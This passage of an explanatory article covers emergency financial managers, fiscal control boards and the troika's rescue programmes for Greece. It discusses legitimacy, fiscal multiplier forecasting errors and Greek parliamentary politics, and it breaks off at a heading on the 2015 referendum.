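# Emergency Financial Managers and Fiscal Control Boards: What Happens When Appointed Experts or Automated Systems Replace Elected Decision-Makers

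## What these arrangements are and why governments adopt them

Emergency managers, fiscal control boards and lenders' missions let appointed outsiders make or overrule an elected government's financial decisions. They mostly appear when a government can no longer pay its debts. Michigan has sent managers to run Detroit, Flint and other cities. In 2016 the US Congress put a board over Puerto Rico through a law called PROMESA. From 2010 Greece borrowed from the troika (the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, or IMF, acting jointly) on terms that fixed much of its budget. Software can take over public decisions too, as it did at Michigan's unemployment agency from 2013. Technocratic override is the term for any arrangement in which appointed experts or an automated system can replace the decisions of elected officials.

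According to Farmer (2023), roughly 20 U.S. states have laws that allow direct intervention in a city's affairs.

### When a government cannot pay

An American city's financial trouble usually builds over years. *Dictatorships for Democracy* (Gillette 2014), the fullest academic defence of takeovers, describes how services deteriorate, crime and abandoned property rise, and the people and firms that can afford to leave do so. When a country defaults, its banks come under strain and its companies find it harder to borrow abroad and to export (Yared 2019, *Rising Government Debt*).

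A company that cannot pay its debts can go to bankruptcy court, but no such court exists for countries. Some American cities can use Chapter 9 of the federal bankruptcy code. According to the Congressional Research Service (2011), Chapter 9 shields a city from its creditors while it negotiates a plan, but the court cannot interfere with the city's governmental powers. A judge can approve a plan that cuts the debts but cannot run the city. Under the US Code's *Adjustment of Debts of a Municipality*, states keep control of their cities, but a state law cannot force a creditor to accept less than the full debt. A state that wants both new management and smaller debts therefore needs someone inside the city who will file for bankruptcy, and Gillette points out that the takeover board often has the power to file.

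Governments and lenders that intervene have their own financial interests at stake. A state may fear that one city's default will raise borrowing costs for its neighbours or for the state itself. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The State Role in Local Government Financial Distress* found that the 19 states with intervention laws tended to act to protect their own financial standing. States have broad legal power over their cities. *Approaches to Municipal Takeover* quotes the Supreme Court's 1880 statement that a city's powers may be "enlarged, abridged, or entirely withdrawn" at the legislature's pleasure. Lenders to countries want to be repaid, and the IMF openly says that its loan conditions are partly meant to ensure that the borrower can repay and that other countries can then use the money.

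### A manager, a board or a creditors' mission

An emergency manager is a person whom a state appoints to run a distressed city, county or school district in place of its elected officials. Rhode Island intervenes in stages, according to Gillette. The state first appoints an overseer, who approves the city's budgets and helps write a three-year plan. If that fails, a commission takes over contract approval and may abolish city offices. As a last resort, the state appoints a receiver, who can exercise the powers of any municipal officer and file for bankruptcy. Michigan gives its managers at least as much power. According to Talking Points Memo's *Michigan Still Allows Emergency Takeovers of Local Governments*, Detroit's manager, a lawyer, held the powers of the mayor and council and could also sell city assets on his own authority.

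Under a fiscal control board, elected officials stay in office and still draft budgets and financial plans, but these need the board's approval, and the board can usually rewrite them. The board's power comes from its control of the city's cash. In Ohio, a city in a declared fiscal emergency that fails to submit a plan may spend each month no more than 85 percent of what its general fund spent in the same month a year earlier. Whether a board can do more than reject budgets and plans depends on the wording of its statute. When a board in East St. Louis, Illinois, tried to impose its own budget, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the law allowed it only to reject the city's budgets and withhold state funds.

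A creditors' mission trades loans for policies and has no formal power over anyone. The borrowing government sends the IMF a letter of intent, usually with a memorandum that lists the policies it will adopt. Some of these are "prior actions", which it must take before the IMF approves any money. Others are numerical targets, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit or on the public wage bill. The IMF pays in instalments and reviews progress before it releases more, and its board may waive a missed target if it thinks the programme will still succeed. Releasing money only as the borrower carries out agreed policies is called conditionality. The IMF says the borrower has the main responsibility for choosing its policies, which is legally true because a parliament can reject them. But a parliament is much less free to do so if the treasury will run out of money next month.

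All of these arrangements are supposed to end. Elected officials get their powers back once the government passes a test, called the exit condition. Gillette compares takeovers to the dictatorships of the Roman Republic, but modern exit conditions are seldom as clear as the Roman rule, which required dictators to step down after six months, or sooner if they had finished the job.

### The case for override

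The argument starts from a weakness in elected government, which is that today's voters can borrow to spend and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt. Government debt in the advanced economies has risen faster than output since the 1970s, and Yared finds that sound reasons for borrowing, such as wars and financial crises, explain only some of the episodes. He attributes the long rise to politics. A party that expects to lose the next election gains little by leaving money for its successor. When several parties each push spending for their own supporters, each bears only a fraction of the cost. Older voters, whose share of the population has doubled since 1960, tend to care less about the distant future. Alesina and Tabellini (1987), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, had already modeled how debt ends up higher than a neutral planner would choose.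 In their model, the excess grows as the parties move further apart and as the current government becomes more likely to lose.

Economists use the term present bias for giving extra weight to the present. A government gives this year a weight of 1, next year a weight of βδ and the year after that βδ², where δ measures ordinary patience and β, a number below 1, reduces the weight of every future year. Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is so close to 1 that it can be ignored. A spending cut will do 100 units of harm next year and bring 150 units of benefit the year after. Today the government counts the harm as 50 and the benefit as 75, so it promises to make the cut. Next year it counts the harm as 100 and the benefit still as 75, so it puts the cut off again. A government that understands this may want to limit its own later choices. By 2015, 92 countries had adopted fiscal rules such as limits on deficits,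 up from seven in 1990. An override imposes limits from outside when the government has failed to limit itself or its rule has not held.

Governments also adopt these arrangements to gain credibility with investors. If investors doubt that a reform will last, they hold back, and the reform then disappoints. Dhonte (1997), in *Conditionality as an Instrument of Borrower Credibility*, traced this doubt to the government's freedom to reverse its policies, and argued that a government can give up some of that freedom by joining an IMF programme. New York City's crisis in the 1970s fits this account. The state first created a body that could only audit and criticise the city's budget, but lenders still would not accept the city's debt. The state then set up a board with power to reject the city's financial plans and contracts.

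Gillette goes further, arguing that takeovers can serve residents better than the people they elected. In his account, severe distress often follows years in which officials protected by the local political system spent money on things most residents did not want. Those officials are unlikely to reform the system that keeps them in office, but an outsider who needs no votes might. The outsider can also consider the interests of people with no vote in the city, such as its creditors, taxpayers in neighbouring towns and future residents. When takeovers have poor results, Gillette suspects that the boards may have had too little power to restructure local government, and that the remedy may be more intrusion. David Skeel, a law professor who has written with him, told The Nation in *Meet the Legal Theorists Behind the Financial Takeover of Puerto Rico* that the process "is not democratic", but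 defended it as a possible route to a more democratic government afterwards. Credit Slips' *Puerto Rico, its Control Board and the “Two-Step Plan” Story* (2017) describes articles by the two men as the foundation for Puerto Rico's board.

### Central banks and the objection from values

Independent central banks are a narrow precedent for appointing officials to control budgets. Many democracies let unelected officials set interest rates, partly to stop politicians from favouring the short term. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) models which tasks a society should give to career officials. In the model, officials do better when the work takes technical skill, the public has a stable view of the goal, and the decision does not mainly take from some people to give to others. Monetary policy fits these conditions fairly well, although inflation does move wealth between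 debtors and creditors. Budgets fit badly, because elected politicians do better when a policy has losers who must be compensated or when different policies must be traded off against each other, and a budget involves both. The published version (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) leaves it ambiguous who should handle redistributive tasks, so the theory does not rule out overriding elected officials. The theory also includes a less flattering motive for doing so, since politicians like to hand over risky decisions so that somebody else takes the blame.

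The general objection to overriding elected officials is that deciding who bears a loss is a dispute over values, and elections are the usual way to settle those. Suppose a city is $10 million short. An accountant can work out how much it would save by closing two fire stations, cutting pensions or paying bondholders less, and how much it would raise from higher water rates, but accounting can't determine who ought to lose. Other budget questions are technical, such as the size of the fiscal multiplier, which is how much output changes for each dollar or euro of change in government spending or taxes. Experts can estimate it, though they can get it wrong.

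Gillette writes that expertise justifies helping a city plan its budget, because such help takes the city's own goals as given. But he justifies replacing elected officials by claiming that local politics has failed, and that case depends heavily on why cities go broke. In one survey of Ohio local governments that he cites, 47 percent of respondents from distressed places blamed plant closings, which no council controls. USAPP's *State appointed managers are no better than local officials* (2023) argues that adverse economic conditions are the typical cause of distress and that managers are no better equipped to deal with them; it recommends state aid and debt relief. Gillette's answer is that the factory may have left because taxes were high and services poor, which is sometimes true but hard to check in any single case. The argument for overriding elected officials is much stronger where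 a council overspent for a decade than where the main employer shut.

Other legal scholars object to state takeovers even when the emergency is real. Anderson (2012), in *Democratic Dissolution*, calls the recent growth in state powers startling. She grants that cities that cannot pay their debts are an urgent problem, but thinks Michigan and Rhode Island gave up too much local democracy to solve it. Schragger (2016) considers takeovers both undemocratic and bad policy, because states that take power from cities have not governed them better.

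### Three ways a decision can be rightful

Both sides are arguing about legitimacy. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) asks what could give people a moral duty to obey a collective decision they dislike, and he draws two answers from Abraham Lincoln's phrases "by the people" and "for the people".

Input legitimacy is acceptance of a decision as rightful because those affected had a say in it. A homeowner who voted against a property tax increase pays it anyway because the town held a fair vote. Output legitimacy is acceptance of a decision because it produces good results. Residents may accept an unelected manager's decisions, for example, because the streetlights work again and the ambulances come. For Scharpf, output legitimacy also requires safeguards against the use of power for special interests or against minorities, including courts, individual rights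 and officials who answer to voters. An override that fixes the budget but suspends some of those safeguards therefore has a weaker claim to output legitimacy than its financial results alone would support.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) defines throughput legitimacy by the quality of the process between public input and policy results: whether it is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. With this kind of legitimacy, people accept a decision because the process was open and fair. A control board has some throughput legitimacy if it publishes its calculations, holds a hearing on a school closure and gives reasons for its decision, even though no voter chose the board. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that a good process cannot make up for people's lack of a say or for bad results,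 but a bad process can damage the legitimacy that comes from having a say and from good results.

When acceptance runs out, backlash follows: protest, votes for the override's opponents, repeal, lawsuits, or the dismissal of the managers.

### How mistakes get corrected

Every government makes mistakes, so it matters how an arrangement finds and undoes them. Correcting a mistake takes five steps: noticing it, reporting it, getting the report to someone with the power to reverse the decision, reversing it, and repairing the harm. These steps are a working way to compare cases and do not come from the literature.

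If a city overcharges a neighbourhood for water, a resident can complain to her councillor, who raises it at a meeting, and the council can correct the rate and pay refunds. Under an emergency manager, she can still complain to her councillor, but the council can no longer change the rate, so her complaint has no effect unless the manager has some reason to listen. Under a creditors' mission, the finance minister may agree with the complaint and still need the lenders' consent to act.

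Elected governments also fail to notice, report or correct mistakes. Many people noticed and reported decades of rising debt, for example, but few governments reversed it. A fair comparison has to identify which of these steps the elected government was already failing at before the takeover.

### The selection problem

That comparison is difficult because states take over places that are already in crisis. These places will look bad next to ordinary cities whatever the manager does, but many will look better than they did in their own worst year, because some crises pass by themselves.

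A city's later record may not show whether a state takeover worked. House prices in New York City rose by 0.9 percent in 1974–75, then by 2.2 and 4.8 percent in the two years after the state stepped in, but Gillette, who reports the figures, adds that the city's increases lagged behind national ones until 1979–80. Other cities fall back into financial trouble. Hamtramck, Michigan, was in state receivership in the 1970s and again from 2000 to 2007, asked to file for bankruptcy in 2010, and was back in a declared financial emergency by 2013. That could mean that the takeovers failed, or that Hamtramck's economy was too weak for anyone to fix the city's finances.

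A study of takeovers needs a comparison group of similarly distressed places that kept their elected officials in charge. *Decree or democracy?* (Singla, Spreen and Shumberger, 2023) matched eight takeovers with such governments and used staggered difference-in-differences. This method measures how much each taken-over government's finances changed after the takeover and subtracts the change in its matches over the same period, allowing for the fact that the takeovers began in different years. The sample is small, and researchers can match governments only on what they can measure. *Municipal Takeovers*, a study of Michigan, found that the state's definition of financial distress was loose enough for officials to apply it unevenly. Two cities with identical accounts may therefore differ in whatever led the state to take over only one of them, and that difference could affect how each recovers.

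## Greece, 2010 to 2018: the rescue programme and its forecasting errors

Greece's elected governments caused most of its fiscal problems before any lender had a say in the budget. The IMF's *Greece* (2013), an evaluation of the first rescue loan, traces the problems to the years around the country's adoption of the euro in 2001. Cheaper borrowing cut the government's interest bill from 11.5 percent of GDP in the mid-1990s to 5 percent in the mid-2000s, but governments spent more than the savings on public wages and pensions. By the end of 2009 public debt was 129 percent of GDP. The official accounts were also unreliable. In October 2009 a new government raised the projected deficit for that year from 4 percent of GDP to 12.5 percent, and the final estimate was 15.5 percent.

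The IMF did little about this problem before the crisis. Its teams visiting Greece had warned repeatedly about the state of the public accounts, but senior staff played the warnings down, according to interviews in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016). The office reviews the fund's work separately from the staff who run its programmes. By spring 2010 foreign demand for Greek bonds was drying up, and large repayments were due in May.

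### How the programme worked

In early May 2010 Greece and the troika agreed on a three-year programme with €110 billion in loans. Euro-area governments lent €80 billion, which the European Commission pooled, and the IMF lent €30 billion, its largest loan relative to a member's financial stake in the fund. The loans were meant to cover the government's deficits, repay bonds falling due in 2010 and 2011, and provide up to €10 billion for the banks. Under the plan, Greece would borrow from private investors again in 2012.

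Each quarter, officials from the three institutions compared Greece's accounts with the targets in the memorandum and negotiated the next set of measures. The IMF's board and the euro area's finance ministers then each decided whether to release their share of the next instalment. In practice the two decisions depended on each other, because the IMF does not pay out unless other lenders have covered the rest of the country's financing needs.

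The lenders set a limit of €5.7 billion on the Greek government's cash deficit before interest payments by the end of 2010. The deficit was €5.5 billion, so Greece met the target. But the target did not count unpaid bills, and the government had let about €3 billion of them build up. The lenders then changed the target's definition to include them.

The lenders added more conditions as they discovered how little the Greek administration could carry out. The first programme contained about 22 structural conditions a year, such as laws to pass or tax offices to reorganise, compared with about five a year in IMF programmes approved in 2008. By the fifth review, one of the actions Greece had to take before receiving money had nine parts. The European side's documents on structural reform ran to roughly 1,800 pages.

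The three institutions never settled on a clear division of labour. The Commission negotiated on behalf of the euro-area governments, checked that measures complied with European law, and supplied most of the reforms meant to make Greek firms more competitive. The IMF had experience of designing rescue programmes and could decide faster. The European Central Bank (ECB) had the strongest claim to lead on the banks, although it had little expertise in supervising them. It also kept Greek banks supplied with cash and bought Greek government bonds. Critics, including the European Parliament, saw a conflict of interest in its role. When the IMF lends to members of other currency unions, the regional central bank never negotiates on the lenders' side.

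Officials told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that each of the three institutions effectively had a veto. The lenders usually settled their differences before meeting the Greek government, which sped up negotiations. But to change a basic assumption, such as the growth forecast, they had to reopen their own agreement before anyone could raise the change with Athens.

### What the IMF's staff found in 2013

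The recession was far worse than the programme had projected. Output in 2012 was 17 percent below its 2009 level, against a projected fall of 5.5 percent. Unemployment reached 25 percent, against a projected 15 percent. The banks lost 30 percent of their deposits. Yet the troika largely kept its original growth projections until the fifth review, in December 2011, when it lowered them.

As output fell short of its forecasts, the troika also raised its forecast for debt. In 2010 it expected debt to peak at about 155 percent of GDP in 2013, after allowing for revised data. By July 2011 it expected 170 percent. Private employers cut huge numbers of jobs, while the state made only limited plans to reduce its own workforce. The programme made little progress against tax evasion by people with high incomes.

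The IMF's evaluators also listed successes. Greece cut its primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) by 8 percent of GDP in two years, slightly more than the target, during a deep recession. A pension law raised the retirement age from 60 to 65 and tied pensions to lifetime earnings instead of the last five years' pay, which reduced the system's projected annual deficit in 2060 from 12.5 to 2.5 percent of GDP. Greece kept the euro, as its government wanted. The programme also gave the euro area time to build a rescue fund for other members, so the evaluators called it a "holding operation".

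The defenders' best argument is that Greece would have had to cut its deficit even faster without the loans. If it had defaulted in May 2010, it could no longer have borrowed to cover its deficit. It would have had to balance its budget before interest almost immediately, starting from a gap of 10.5 percent of GDP in 2009. The programme allowed several years. The evaluators concluded that a deep recession was unavoidable, and they were probably right. But that doesn't establish whether output had to fall by 17 percent, or explain why the lenders expected a fall only a third as large.

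### The assumed multiplier

The fiscal multiplier explains part of the forecasting error. The programme assumed a multiplier of 0.5, so that a spending cut of €1 billion would reduce output by €500 million. That was the average IMF staff had used for advanced economies in the past, but cuts had a larger effect in Greece. Because it used the euro, Greece could not soften the cuts' effect by lowering interest rates or letting its currency fall. Its economy was also fairly closed to trade, so most of the lost spending hit Greek producers. Many households were short of cash and had to cut their own spending when their incomes fell. Later versions of the programme assumed a multiplier about twice as large.

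The multiplier matters a great deal for a country with high debt, because the debt ratio is debt divided by output, and cuts reduce both. Suppose a government adopts measures worth 1 percent of GDP. Output falls by m percent, where m is the multiplier. If taxes take a share t of output, the government loses t·m in revenue, so its deficit shrinks by only 1 − t·m. Meanwhile the existing debt, d times GDP, is now measured against a smaller economy, which raises the ratio by about d·m. The change in the debt ratio in the first year, in percentage points, is therefore roughly

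−(1 − t·m) + d·m

If d = 1.3, close to Greece's debt ratio in 2009, and t = 0.4, a multiplier of 0.5 gives −0.8 + 0.65 = −0.15, so the cut slightly lowers the debt ratio. A multiplier of 1.5 gives −0.4 + 1.95 = +1.55, so the same cut raises the ratio by about a point and a half. The cut lowers the ratio only if the multiplier is below 1/(t + d), or about 0.59. The multiplier assumed in the programme was just below that.

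A permanent cut keeps saving money after the first year. If the multiplier is 1.5 and output stays down, the cut saves 0.4 percent of GDP a year, and the debt ratio returns to its starting point after about four years, ignoring interest. High multipliers therefore do not prove that Greece should have avoided cuts altogether, but when multipliers are high, a lender who judges the programme by next year's debt ratio will see failure and may ask for more cuts.

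The European targets for Greece's deficit were set as a share of GDP. When GDP fell more than expected, the troika routinely lowered the permitted deficit in euros to keep the ratio on target, and Greece had to find further deficit-cutting measures. In 2011 the government adopted an additional package worth 10.5 percent of GDP over four years. Greek officials later described a vicious circle in which a deeper recession led to more measures, which deepened the recession again.

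### Blanchard and Leigh's test

In October 2012 the IMF published evidence that the error went beyond Greece. Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and Leigh set out the test in full in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013). They reasoned that if forecasters had used the right multiplier, their growth forecasts would already include the effect of the cuts, so the size of a country's planned cuts should not predict its forecast error. If the multiplier was too small, growth should have fallen furthest short of forecast in the countries planning the biggest cuts.

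They took 26 European economies and the IMF's forecasts from the spring of 2010, and estimated

forecast error = α + β × planned fiscal tightening

The forecast error is actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus forecast growth. Planned tightening is the forecast improvement in the budget balance over the same years, as a percentage of GDP, excluding the effects of the business cycle and one-off items. If the forecasters assumed the correct multiplier, β, the coefficient on planned tightening, should be zero. The estimate was −1.095, with a t-statistic of −4.3, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if β were zero. On average, a country that planned to tighten by 4 percent of GDP did about 3.3 percentage points worse, relative to its growth forecast, than one that planned to tighten by 1 percent. Planned tightening accounted for about half of the variation in forecast errors.

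Forecasters do not usually set a multiplier explicitly, so the one behind their forecasts has to be guessed. If it was around 0.5, the estimate implies a true value of about 1.5. Blanchard and Leigh concluded only that multipliers were substantially above 1 early in the crisis. They found a similar but slightly weaker pattern in the European Commission's forecasts, which suggests that the Commission made much the same mistake.

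Critics asked whether the result depended on a few countries. When Blanchard and Leigh removed Germany and Greece, which had the two largest policy changes, the coefficient shrank to −0.776 but remained statistically significant. Without the five countries that had IMF programmes, it was −0.812. But a column on the economics website VoxEU cites work from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggesting that the result depends on including Greece. Blanchard and Leigh's own estimates also fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 in size for forecasts covering 2011–12 and 2012–13. CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, later applied the same method and found no evidence that multipliers were still higher than before the crisis.

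If the OECD's researchers are right, the case for high multipliers across Europe is weaker, but Greece would still stand out for having both very large cuts and a very large forecasting error. A regression on Greece alone cannot separate the multiplier from everything else that was going wrong there, so any argument about Greece's multiplier has to rest on other evidence.

### How long the correction took

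Some economists foresaw the error before the programme began. In April 2010 Gros and Alcidi argued that Greece's multiplier might be as high as 2.5 and that output would fall by 15 percent. They were in a minority, and the average private forecast in May 2010 was even more optimistic than the troika's.

Doubts about the debt were more common, including inside the IMF. The fund's rules allowed a loan this large only if the borrower's debt was sustainable "with high probability", and its staff could not confirm that it was. The usual remedy is a debt restructuring, in which bondholders accept lower or later payments. The Commission, the ECB and several euro-area governments had already ruled this out when they brought in the IMF in late March 2010. They feared losses at European banks and a panic over other countries' bonds, eighteen months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.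 Some senior IMF officials thought Greece could manage without a restructuring, some thought an orderly one was feasible, and others also doubted that the debt was sustainable but considered a restructuring too risky or impossible in the time available.

The IMF then changed its rule, which it had written to protect itself from pressure to lend to countries that probably could not repay. The new version allowed a very large loan to a country with doubtful debts if the crisis was at high risk of spreading to other countries. Staff put the change into two sentences of the report on the Greek loan without telling the executive board in advance. Few board members understood the change until one of them raised it during the meeting that approved the loan.

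After that, the officials who could have corrected the programme were slow to do so, partly because they had defended it in public. In September 2010 IMF staff joined Greek officials at meetings with investors in London, Paris and Frankfurt to argue that the programme was viable. A former senior staff member told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that the staff had put so much into selling the programme that they could not quickly change their position. The IMF began to press for a restructuring in early 2011. In July, euro-area leaders agreed in principle to cut the present value of privately held debt by 21 percent, which soon proved too little. The programme review that month kept the old growth forecast and raised expected privatisation revenue from about €10 billion in the original plan to €50 billion, although Greece had sold very little.

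The forecast was corrected and the budget targets were eased in December 2011, nineteen months after the loan. In the debt restructuring of March and April 2012, bondholders exchanged about €199 billion of Greek bonds for new securities and lost 53 percent of the face value. Greece gained about €100 billion in present value, more than half of that year's GDP.

By the time of the exchange, many private creditors had already been repaid in full from the rescue loans as their bonds matured, or had sold their bonds as the ECB bought. Central banks' holdings were exempt. More of the loss therefore fell on the remaining creditors and on taxpayers in the lending countries. The exchange also wiped out the capital of Greek banks, which held about €40 billion of government bonds against €22 billion of core capital, and the second programme had to set aside €50 billion to rebuild it. The IMF's evaluators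 judged that an early restructuring "would have been better for Greece", although the euro-area governments would not accept it.

The IMF took longer to fix the lending rule, removing the exemption in January 2016, more than five and a half years after creating it. Its staff explained that delaying a restructuring can hurt the borrower and does not reliably stop a panic, since investors can still see the debt.

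Later that year, the Independent Evaluation Office criticised how the fund had reached its decisions. IMF staff had never rigorously estimated how far the effects of a Greek debt restructuring might spread, even though fear of contagion was the reason for avoiding one. The office called the board's role "at best perfunctory". It also found that staff had prepared some sensitive documents outside the normal channels, and it waited more than a year for others. It recommended new procedures to limit political intervention in the IMF's technical analysis. Christine Lagarde, who had become the fund's managing director in July 2011, replied that the office had not shown such intervention to be a problem, but she accepted the other four recommendations with some reservations.

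These reviews are a strength of the arrangement. The IMF's rules require an evaluation after every exceptionally large loan, and the fund published findings that embarrassed it. But the reviews came after the fact, and no Greek official or citizen could require the lenders to revisit a forecast while the programme was running.

### The Commission's view and the case against Greek governments

The Commission and the IMF disagreed on several points besides the debt. The Commission's original plan, from January 2010, would have cut Greece's deficit to the European limit of 3 percent of GDP by 2012. The programme moved the deadline to 2014, and Greek officials later called the Commission's plan too ambitious and legalistic. The Commission saw no need to force down private-sector pay, while the IMF's evaluators thought that the lack of early action on private wages may have led to job losses.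 The evaluators also noted that the Commission had no experience of crisis management and had struggled to enforce its own budget rules. Some European officials told the Independent Evaluation Office that the programmes, including Greece's, had succeeded because the euro area had stayed together.

Others say that Greek governments did not carry out the programme. In her 2016 reply, Lagarde attributed the depth of the recession to resistance from vested interests, severe implementation problems and repeated political crises, which led to recurring fears that Greece would leave the euro. There is good evidence for this. Parliament passed laws opening closed professions and speeding up investment permits, but the government delayed implementing them. Privatisation barely started. Tax offices remained understaffed, and the government met its target for auditing wealthy taxpayers largely by offering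 temporary incentives. Ireland, which had a similar programme, carried out its conditions on time and recovered.

A Greek insider, quoted first in the Guardian and later by the public radio network APR, said that troika officials had refused to accept that the programme was off target, "hiding behind our failure to implement structural reforms".

The evidence supports the insider more than Lagarde on one point. Greece fell short mainly on the structural reforms, which were supposed to produce growth, but it made larger budget cuts than the programme first planned, and those cuts reduced growth. The budget balance before interest, adjusted for the recession, improved by about 13 percent of potential GDP from 2009 to 2011. Raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1 on cuts of that size adds about 6.5 percentage points to the loss of output, a little over half of the 11.5-point gap between the forecast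 for 2012 and the outcome. A multiplier of about 1.4 would account for the whole gap. This rough calculation assumes that nothing else differed from the forecast, although a great deal did.

It is also unclear whether faster reform would have made the forecast accurate. IMF staff reviewed the fund's crisis programmes and concluded in 2015 that structural reforms had probably brought only modest growth in the short term. Portugal's government carried out most of its programme, yet output there also fell short of a forecast based on a fiscal multiplier of 0.5. Economists studying Portugal for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that a multiplier of 1.1 would have removed the cumulative forecast error. A multiplier of 0.5 was about right for Ireland, because its economy is much more open and more of the effect of its cuts fell on imports.

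Politics made things worse. Talk of leaving the euro drained the banks of deposits, and the Independent Evaluation Office thought that the political crisis would have made almost any multiplier look too small. But part of that crisis came from the recession, and part from how the lenders and the government had set up the programme. Greek officials said the short 2010 negotiations left little time to consult the civil servants who would carry out the measures, so the conditions made poor use of local knowledge. Weak implementation and high multipliers were therefore partly the same problem. From the figures, I think the multiplier explains at least as much of the missed forecast as weak implementation does, though nobody can divide the blame precisely.

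### The second programme and its results

A second programme replaced the first in March 2012, with €144.7 billion committed by European lenders and €28 billion by the IMF. By then the troika had lowered its growth forecasts and restructured the privately held debt, but it still forecast too much growth. According to the IMF's *Greece* (2017), its staff's evaluation of this second loan, the programme projected that output would shrink by almost 5 percent in 2012, hold steady in 2013, and then grow by 2.5 to 3 percent a year. Output shrank by 7.3 percent in 2012 and 3.2 percent in 2013, grew by 0.4 percent in 2014, and shrank slightly in 2015. The programme projected that unemployment would peak at 19 percent, but it reached 27.5 percent.

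IMF staff argued for a slower fiscal adjustment, but the Greek government and its European partners wanted a fast one, partly to show commitment to the European budget rules, and the IMF agreed. The programme aimed to improve the primary balance by about 7 percent of GDP within three years, and the government had not yet identified most of the measures for the later years. Greece had six prime ministers and nine finance ministers during the programme. The lenders completed five of the sixteen planned reviews, and the IMF cancelled its loan in January 2016. The IMF's evaluators thought that any programme might have failed under those political conditions, but that less ambitious targets and less optimistic forecasts would have improved the chances of success.

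The European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's permanent rescue fund, financed a third programme from 2015 to August 2018. IMF staff estimated that in 2016 Greece ran an overall deficit of 2.3 percent of GDP but a primary surplus of 0.9 percent, compared with a primary deficit of more than 10 percent in 2009. The economy had barely begun to recover, with growth of 0.4 percent in 2016 and unemployment at 23.2 percent. Public debt was about 184 percent of GDP, up from 129 percent before the first loan, and the IMF considered it unsustainable without further relief. The IMF's board was still divided in February 2017 over how large a surplus Greece should run, with most directors content with about 1.5 percent of GDP and some wanting 3.5 percent by 2018.

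## Greece, 2010 to 2022: elections, the referendum and the courts

Greece's parliament voted for every memorandum. Elections went ahead, and the winners formed governments. But members of parliament had almost no influence over what was in the bills, and rejecting a bill risked a default.

### How parliament voted

The government signed the first memorandum on 3 May 2010, and parliament passed it three days later as an annex to a law. *Economic Emergency and the Loss of Faith in the Greek Constitution* (Marketou 2015) recounts that members had less than three days to read the bill and one day to debate it. The memorandum ran to 80 pages, and the Greek translation contained errors. Some members of the government later admitted they hadn't had time to read it. A single article approved the whole package, so nobody could propose amending a particular cut. The government said it had to hurry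 because €10 billion of bonds fell due on 19 May and it could not repay them without the loan.

The Greek constitution requires a three-fifths majority, or 180 of the 300 members of parliament, to hand constitutional powers to an international organisation. Left-wing members argued that the memorandum did this and so needed 180 votes, but the government had only 172. Parties on the right replied that the agreements had no legal character, although the government's own report described the memorandum as an "integral part" of the bill.

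Later packages came in the same way, often because lenders required them before paying the next instalment. The November 2012 measures put about 800 pages into one article. In July 2015 members of parliament received a 977-page bill late on a Monday and were due to vote on it that Wednesday, according to The Press Project's *Greek parliament president a coup is taking place*. Most of the bill was a new code of civil procedure, which had little to do with the emergency.

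Greek governments share the blame for this. The lenders set the deadlines, but ministers chose the emergency procedures, and overloaded bills were common in Greece long before 2010. Ministers also relied heavily on decrees that took effect before parliament had voted on them. In June 2013 the government used one to shut down the public broadcaster, against the wishes of its coalition partners. The Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, found the interruption of service illegal, but the broadcaster stayed closed. Marketou and Dekastros (2015), in *Constitutional Change Through Euro Crisis Law*, judge that parliament was functioning worse than at any time since the military dictatorship fell in 1974.

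### The abandoned referendum and the Papademos government

Pasok, the main centre-left party, signed the first memorandum after winning the election of October 2009 with the slogan "there is money" and a promise of no austerity. Strikes and violent protests followed the first loan, and three bank employees died when someone set fire to their branch during a march. The nearest thing to a public vote on the memorandum was the local elections of November 2010, which Pasok won after the prime minister, George Papandreou, told voters to treat them as a verdict on the programme.

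At the end of October 2011 Papandreou announced a referendum on the second loan, which came with a cut in privately held debt and more austerity. The German and French leaders summoned him to Cannes, where they told him that the question had to be whether Greece stayed in the euro and that Greece would not receive the next loan instalment until the result was known. Many Greek politicians, including some in Pasok, also opposed the vote. He withdrew the proposal on 3 November and resigned within days.

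Parliament then installed Loukas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB who had never stood for election. Pasok, its centre-right rival New Democracy, and a small far-right party supported his government. He was supposed to secure the second loan and then hold elections.

His government was legal and had strong parliamentary support, with 255 of the 300 members voting confidence in it. The lenders' accompanying demand is harder to defend. Euro-area governments wanted the leaders of the two main parties to commit in personal letters to the terms of the loan, so that the programme would survive whichever of them won the coming election. This was reasonable from the lenders' side, since they were about to lend well over €100 billion and Greek governments had a record of passing reforms and not carrying them out. But it meant that the two parties most likely to govern had settled the main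 issue of the election before the campaign began.

In February 2012 parliament passed the second package during a large and violent protest outside. Dozens of members of the governing parties refused to vote for it, and their parties expelled them.

### The governing parties collapse

Voters reacted in the May 2012 election. Pasok and New Democracy together won 32 percent of the vote, down from 77.4 percent in 2009. Syriza, an alliance of left-wing groups that rejected the memoranda, rose from under 5 percent to 16.8 percent. Golden Dawn, a violent ultra-nationalist party, rose from less than 0.3 percent to about 7 percent and entered parliament for the first time. The far-right party that had supported Papademos lost all its seats.

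Nobody could form a government, so Greece voted again in June, after weeks of warnings from abroad that the country might have to leave the euro. New Democracy came first with 29.7 percent and Syriza second with 26.9 percent. New Democracy formed a coalition with Pasok and a small left-wing party. The three had won about 48 percent of the vote, but they had a comfortable majority of seats because Greek law then gave the leading party 50 extra. All three had promised to renegotiate the terms of the loan while keeping the euro.

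Syriza won the next election, in January 2015, with 36.3 percent against New Democracy's 27.8. Golden Dawn came third with 6.3 percent, even though its leaders were awaiting trial. Pasok, which had won 44 percent in 2009, took less than 5. Syriza formed a government with the Independent Greeks, a right-wing nationalist party that agreed with it on little except opposing the memoranda.

### The 2015 referendum

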